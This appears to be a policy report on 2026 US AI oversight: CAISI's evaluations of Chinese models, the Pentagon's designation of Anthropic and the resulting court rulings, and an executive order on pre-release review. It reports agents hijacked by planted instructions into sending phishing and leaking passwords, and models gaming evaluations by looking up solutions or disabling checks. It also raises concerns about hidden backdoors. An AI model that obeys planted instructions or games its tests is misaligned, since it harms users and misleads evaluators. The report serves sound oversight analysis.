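| Does an AI agent obey malicious instructions planted in its work (hijacking)? | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as agents using the American frontier models |
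| Does the model comply with overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak? | DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent, the American models with 8 percent |
| How well does it do at software engineering and hacking? | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| What does it cost to use? | One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 sets of tasks |

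In a hijacking test, the agent gets an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and one message contains an attacker's instruction. Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulations sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The hijacking result is the most useful finding for a company choosing a model, because the company's own agents would do the damage.

The 94 percent jailbreak figure is a good reason for a business not to put an unprotected DeepSeek chatbot on its website. It doesn't measure how much extra help a determined criminal would get from the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak, so that help depends on what information the model can supply.

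Lutnick went further, and NIST quotes him as saying that the evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking tests don't support such a general conclusion about foreign AI, since CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company. The tests may still be sound, and readers should judge them separately from Lutnick's promotion of American AI.

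CAISI has kept assessing Chinese models as they improve. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this model, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on May 1, 2026, put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the frontier. This estimate compares scores across a suite of tasks over time, and it means roughly that the best American model of August 2025 would have scored the same. It is based on publicly released models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased ones, so the gap between what each country possesses may be different.

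The July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was another joint effort with Britain, and the most alarming of the series. The first of its two parts used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 real flaws in the software that browsers use to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, which NIST reports was better than the previous leader among open-weight models, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each milestone on the way to a working attack, and according to Tabbit's review of the assessment (2026), Kimi K3 never reached the last one, running code of its own choosing on the target.

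The second part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, ending with the theft of data. The model could use up to 100 million tokens. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps are harder, so Kimi K3 was further behind the American models than those averages suggest. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

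The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone told it to and gave it initial network access. Its safeguards didn't stop it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with both kinds of task "without pushback". Kimi K3 is a bigger concern for a small company with poor security than the models that scored higher, because nobody can withdraw its weights or ban an abusive user.

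The newest assessment on NIST's list concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, 2026.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as well as new guidance on testing methods, after the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that instruction on June 9, 2026. The later publications complicate the common account that CAISI has gone silent. Five months after the Journal's report, for example, the Associated Press wrote in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research".

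Most likely, the restriction applies only to American models, or officials have relaxed it for Chinese ones. Every assessment listed since early 2025 is of a Chinese model. CAISI can test an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's permission or a promise of confidentiality. American developers give it confidential access to unreleased models, and a bad result could hurt sales or help attackers find weaknesses. The public therefore gets official measurements for models that American officials would like people to avoid, but almost none for the models that most Americans use.

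### Criticism of the methods, and CAISI's answers

CAISI's own statistics paper, NIST AI 800-3, raises a problem that affects most of the numbers above. ExecutiveGov summarises its distinction between benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, an estimate of how a model would do on the wider population of similar questions. The o1 test is a good example. In percentages, o1 beat the best comparison model by 45 to 35, which is 18 challenges out of 40 against 14. As a statement about those 40 challenges, that is simply true. If they are a random sample of all such challenges, each score has a standard error of:

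√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.079

The standard error is about 8 percentage points for o1 and nearly the same for the other model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 11 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Both models attempted the same challenges, so a paired analysis would be more precise, but solving four more challenges is not enough to show that o1 was a much better hacker in general. NIST AI 800-3 recommends a statistical model that estimates both each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability, which makes better use of a small test.

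The network test has the same weakness. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. That one success does prove that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, which may be enough for a security warning.

Researchers at Princeton University made a different objection when CAISI asked for comments on its guide to automated testing. They wrote that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient as an evaluation objective" and that evaluators should measure reliability too. A model that solves 80 percent of tasks might fail on the same fifth every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. Both would get the same score, but the second would be much harder to use safely. CAISI had already acknowledged in its draft that the guide focused on capabilities and that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.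 That focus is reasonable for one document but would be too narrow for CAISI's work as a whole, because agents that act on people's behalf can do damage by failing in unexpected ways.

Models also cheat on tests. CAISI's staff reported on its research blog that they found models searching the internet for solutions to hacking challenges, and crashing a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On programming tasks, some models switched off the checks that would have exposed their mistakes. A test that counts these as successes overstates the model's skill. Evaluators can block internet access and read the records of each attempt, but reading them takes a long time, and a better model may cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

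Outsiders find it hard to check CAISI's results. Tabbit notes that the full prompts and tools from the Kimi K3 assessment are not public. Withholding them is reasonable to a degree, since a program that helps a model break into networks would also help criminals. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists transparency and reproducibility among its aims, and an outside laboratory can't reproduce a test without knowing what the model was told to do. Giving the full materials to a few trusted universities would partly solve this.

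The largest gap is between a model's score and the harm it might cause. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people get from using a model. The cleanest way to measure it is an experiment in which one group has the model and another doesn't:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

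This measures what officials care about, but it is expensive. Suppose 10 percent of people can complete a difficult laboratory task unaided, and a model raises that to 20 percent. An experimenter would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. Recruiting 400 people for every new model is hardly practical, especially when developers release several a year, so automated tests will remain the main tool even though they measure something slightly different.

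CAISI has also looked for outside help with test questions. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of questions meant to help agencies judge a model's chemical risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI.

### Money, staff and leadership

CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about an eighth of what Britain, which has a much smaller AI industry, gives its AI Security Institute. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, still far below the roughly $80 million that the ABC News comparison implies for the British institute. If each employee costs $250,000 with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. Longterm Wiki listed six technical teams as of April 2026, including ones for hacking, agent security,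 and chemistry and biology, so on that assumption the teams could average six or seven people at most.

The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI has nothing similar of its own, although the Energy Department laboratories in the TRAINS taskforce run some of the world's largest supercomputers. For many tests, the main expense is skilled staff rather than computing. Ten attempts at the simulated network, using 100 million tokens each, would cost $5,000 per model at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. Building a realistic network and working out what the model did in it takes skilled people, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government salary.

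Britain's institute cannot block a release either, but it has more money and more stable backing than CAISI. A president who wanted a better-equipped CAISI could make some progress by asking Congress for a larger budget, without any new regulatory powers.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Elizabeth Kelly, the first, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and dismissed them within days. Chris Fall followed and resigned in July after three months. No one gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*), and federal oversight of AI was again without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the head of NIST was also doing the job. This turnover is a practical problem because CAISI relies on companies' goodwill, and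 a laboratory deciding whether to share its most valuable secret will want to know who will be in charge.

### Should a civilian agency test frontier models?

After Executive Order 14409 left NIST with only a consulting role, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two of the president's advisers on June 26, 2026, to defend CAISI. He argued that open findings help every other researcher who tests AI, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also thought CAISI had become a "trusted resource" for American developers. Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to allow publication where possible.

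As a civilian tester, CAISI also avoids the security agencies' conflict of interest, because it has no operations that depend on the models it tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence. Such evidence is hard to provide from inside a classified programme.

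The case for the security agencies starts with their secret knowledge of software flaws and foreign hackers, which CAISI lacks. They also have secure buildings, staff with clearances and budgets far larger than CAISI's $10 million. They can keep test results secret, and some results should stay secret for a while. For example, a public report that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller would warn the operators, but it would also show criminals that the attack is possible.

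That last argument supports delayed publication more than permanent secrecy. Security researchers who find a flaw in commercial software commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. CAISI could do something similar by telling the developer first and publishing a summary once the developer has fixed the problem or the model has been on sale for a few months. Some findings, especially in biology, have no fix and should stay private for longer. Most of what CAISI has published so far, such as how far a model gets on average in a simulated attack, would be safe to publish under this rule.

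The Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety, where the regulator has legal powers that CAISI lacks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, and it can set binding standards under a statute. It buys the cars for its safety ratings from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's consent. CAISI can likewise test any model already on sale without the developer's consent. It would need a law to require testing before release, and members of Congress have introduced bills on mandatory testing.

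Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

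Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it might bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but CAISI publishes so little about American models that outsiders could not tell if it had.

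## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In early 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The designation shuts a supplier out of certain government contracts. It applies to a developer, whereas CAISI and the weapons laboratories assess models. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Two federal courts have since ruled on it, with opposite results.

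### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Before the designation, the government had trusted Anthropic with sensitive work. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

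In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the military may use Claude, since the Pentagon did not want any supplier to be able to veto lawful operations.

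On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

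### What the government barred

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also in a post, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

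Hegseth's post went much further than the formal designation. AEI quotes Lin as writing that, under the post, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot "could not serve as a defense contractor". The Justice Department did not defend that position. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department conceded in the California case that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation did not stop them from using it as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

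Civilian agencies quickly followed the president's order. The Treasury dropped Claude within a week. NNSA had spent two years working with Anthropic on nuclear risk. It told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used the company's models, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The president's order may therefore have interrupted some of the government's own safety work.

### The two statutes

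Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to federal agencies more widely. Both laws require the head of the agency to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". According to Lawfare, these powers had only one publicly reported use before 2026.

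| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Procedure | Consult procurement officials and notify committees of Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first; in an urgent case, as soon as practicable afterwards |
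| What the agency can bar | Supplying products or services for the Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

Because the two laws send challenges to different courts, Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

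### The case for treating a developer as a security risk

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasoning in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also thought Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. By his later account, Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call in real time to request an exception to one of the company's two limits. Finally, he complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a Pentagon software supplier, though Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

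The appeals judges had asked in April whether Anthropic could affect models it had already delivered, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Undisputed evidence in the California case showed that it could not, contradicting the claim about remote interference. Once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

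A better version of the argument concerns how a model is trained before delivery. Training determines much of what a model will refuse to do, and nobody can yet identify those refusals by reading the weights. A developer that objects to some lawful uses could secretly train its next model to refuse them, and a commander might discover this only in combat. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, but tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a related point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He faults Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

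That is a real problem for a military buyer. Even Lawfare, which found serious legal flaws in the designation, accepted that Claude raises some concerns about its vendor's reliability. But the problem is mainly a reason to buy from someone else. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed by stating its limits openly and repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, which is not how a saboteur would behave.

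### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued first that the statutes are about hostile acts. Both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", as covering only things similar to the earlier items. On that reading, a limit the supplier writes into its contract isn't manipulation. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

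The company also said that Hegseth had not looked for a milder remedy. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply have declined to buy Claude. Notice & Comment likewise contrasts the rarely used 2018 statute with the ordinary procurement channels the Pentagon could have used to wind down the relationship. Lin found nothing in the record about what less intrusive measures the department had considered.

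Anthropic had no formal notice or chance to respond before the designation took effect. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the March 3 determination itself until March 19. The government relied on the exception for urgent cases, but that is hard to reconcile with an email Michael sent Amodei about the latest draft contract on the morning of March 4, which said "I think we are very close here".

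Finally, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, in violation of the First Amendment. Agencies have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, but they generally can't use it to retaliate against critics.

### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

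The most damaging evidence on motive was Michael's memorandum, in which he said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic had a constitutional right to be heard before the government acted, that the company did not fit the definition in Section 3252, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to order a boycott by defence contractors. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers under the separation of powers. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk notes.

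### The appeals court ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. His claim was premature because the court had ruled only on emergency relief for Anthropic.

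The government won the full case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas found the procedure fair because the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. He rejected the speech claim because he found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI.

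In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a refusal that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly. It looks less serious in Lin's account, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary describes her as arguing that it did, which must be an error, since the majority held that view.) Bloomberg reports that at the May hearing she had called the designation an overreach and said she saw no evidence of malice.

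The wording of the statutes explains part of the split between the courts. Lin applied a law about adversaries, while Katsas applied one about "any person", so he could uphold the exclusion without treating Anthropic as an adversary. The rulings on speech are harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, since it implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from a later filing in which the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract. That inference is one of the weaker steps in her reasoning. But a refusal to sign doesn't explain why Michael counted press statements as evidence of risk, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor's commercial business.

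### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

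The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear a case doesn't decide its outcome.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under Section 4713. Lin ruled against the Section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decision.

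### Procurement as a lever over developers

Procurement let the administration quickly pressure a developer. Hegseth went from ultimatum to formal designation in seven days, with no new law or public rulemaking. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, an agency can exclude an American company because of limits it openly places on its product.

The effects also extended beyond the legal ban. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue, if all the measures stood. As a litigant, Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the harm, but contractors do have good reason to be cautious. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's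 products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The trade group CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

A supply-chain risk designation puts less pressure on a company when the government needs its product. In April, with the designation still in force, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Anthropic also did not give up its two limits under the pressure. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have found it much harder to refuse.

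Procurement is a poorly targeted tool for AI safety. Excluding Claude from military systems did not change what the public could do with it. It may also discourage other developers from disclosing what their models can't safely do, which the Pentagon needs to know. A contract can address the military's concern more directly, and agencies can use one to carry out NSPM-11's rule on suppliers.

The courts deferred to the government without relying on technical evidence about Claude. The Pentagon's rules for Section 3252 call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the officials who recommended that designation relied on an analysis from the chief information officer and on Michael's four pages. Katsas nevertheless treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the Defense Secretary's job. Lin also accepted that the government deserves deference on national security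 and can choose its own AI supplier, but she stopped deferring where the evidence contradicted the government's stated reasons and where it interfered in private companies' dealings with each other.

Judges would therefore probably be fairly lenient in reviewing a future administration's decisions about which AI systems the military uses. They would probably be less lenient if it tried to stop a developer from selling a model to other customers, because neither statute gives it that power. When the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls instead.

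## The June 2026 executive order and voluntary review before release

While the Pentagon was in court defending its decision to exclude Anthropic, other officials were trying to get the company's newest model, Mythos, into more federal agencies. Anthropic had revealed in April 2026 that Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The resulting alarm led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, developers can let the government examine their most capable models before release.

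### Mythos and the debate inside the administration

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters a lot who gets it first. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the general public. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, explains that the company shared it with the government and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with a few technology and financial companies whose software supports critical infrastructure.

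By May the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give several dozen more organizations access to Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Officials were already deciding who could use the model, though they had published no procedure for doing so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but Kahn notes that the government looked less closely at OpenAI's plans to widen access.

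Officials disagreed about how the procedure should work. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes early plans for a formal review of all new models, and a milder option in which the government would get first access but could not block a release. National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the tests, but the intelligence agencies wanted to lead them instead.

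Trump's supporters were also divided. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security, though the institute campaigns for such rules.

### The cancelled signing

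Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours before it started, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, had phoned him that morning to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, made similar calls. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he wanted to protect the American lead over China.

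Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. The leaked draft already contained the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing, so he was objecting to what officials might do regardless of the text. OpenAI's experience the following month lent some support to his concern.

Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the White House it could not put the matter off forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and Trump approved the new version on the night of June 1.

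WIRED found few other substantive changes, but responsibility for designing the voluntary framework may have shifted. Sources in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* describe a draft that gave the job to Cairncross. The signed order gives it to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which only have to consult him.

The shorter period makes the work far more manageable for the agencies as well as the companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed to a recent three-month stretch in which developers released six models. The average number under review at any time would be:

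models released per day × days per review

At a rate of six models every 90 days, a 90-day review would mean six models under review at once, and a 30-day review would mean two. The actual numbers would be lower if some of the models fell below the threshold.

### What the order provides

Section 2 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, is about defending computer systems. Besides the directives for civilian networks, it instructs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations have valuable data and few security staff, so they would probably be among the first victims if criminals got a model like Mythos.

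The section also creates the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which must confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which to fix first. If five companies used powerful models to search the same open-source program for flaws, its two volunteer maintainers might receive 400 reports in a week, many of them duplicates or mistakes. A clearinghouse could divide the search among the companies, remove duplicates, and send the volunteers the 10 most dangerous flaws first. The clearinghouse depends on AI companies and infrastructure operators choosing to cooperate.

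Section 3 of the order sets up the review of new models, beginning with a classified benchmark that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold and count as covered frontier models. The public text doesn't specify a threshold score or list the abilities tested. Such a benchmark might include something like the simulated network attack that CAISI used to test Kimi K3.

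The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners then have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

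Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, so an agency can't cite that section as its authority for one. Section 3(c) does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought officials had made the voluntary review compulsory could not sue them for breaking the order.

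### One model's path through the review

In this hypothetical example, the developer of a closed model called Heron wants to release it to partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public on March 15. The steps below combine the order's text with news reports about the framework.

1. In December the developer asks the government whether Heron is likely to be covered. It can't work this out alone because the threshold is classified, although officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
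2. The agencies run the benchmark on Heron, and the NSA director decides that it is covered. Had the decision gone the other way, the review would have ended here.
3. On January 30 the developer gives the government access to a nearly finished version. Heron sits in a high-security environment, and a log records everyone who uses it.
4. Testers discover that Heron can break into a records system that many hospitals use. They tell the developer, and the clearinghouse can help the system's maker prepare and distribute a patch.
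5. The developer and the government agree on a list of partners, including the maker of the records system and several hospital groups. They get Heron on March 1.
6. The developer releases Heron to everyone on March 15.

The developer could withdraw from the review at any step without violating the order. Officials who still had doubts on March 14 could ask for more time, but the order gives them no power to require it and no procedure for settling a disagreement. They would have to persuade the developer or use another law.

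### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported the next day that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

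On August 4, officials went through the framework with selected companies, including Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so the White House could have published the framework. An official gave Axios the rather thin reason that the White House does not have to "broadcast" a document simply because it is unclassified.

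People who had attended the briefings or heard about them described some of the framework's contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and companies have to limit which employees can use the model during it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

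*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

### The review of GPT-5.6

The best-documented review under the new policy took place before the framework was ready. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

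OpenAI had planned a general release but launched a limited preview on June 26 instead. The first group had 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that they could not share details of how officials decided, and that the company simply sent a list of customers and got feedback.

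Altman wrote that extensive safety tests were "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to teiss. OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

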